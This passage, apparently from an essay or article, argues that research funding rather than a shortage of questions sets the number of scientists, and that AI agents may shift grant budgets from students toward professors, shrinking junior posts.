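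The number of scientists depends on how much research governments, universities and donors will pay for, and has never been limited by a shortage of questions. The premise that every answer raises three questions is believable, and it means one question leads to 243 after five rounds. But particle physicists already have thousands of possible measurements that nobody has had time to make, and universities have not hired enough people to clear that backlog. Michael Brenner's prediction on the same panel, "We're just going to get more done", would be true even if the number of scientists stayed the same or fell.

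More money for research could also go entirely to senior people. Suppose a professor and two students complete one project a year, and agents later allow a professor to do the same project without students. If funders then want twice as much research, they can pay for two professors and no students. The number of professors would double, but the total number of scientists would fall from three to two.

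Finkbeiner's argument protects junior posts only if funders pay for much more research and some of the added work consists of tasks that newcomers do better or more cheaply than agents. Otherwise, somebody would have to pay to train newcomers before they are useful, perhaps because science will need supervisors later. Tenured professors will make many of these choices when they decide whether their grant proposals should ask for a student, a postdoc or a larger budget for agents.
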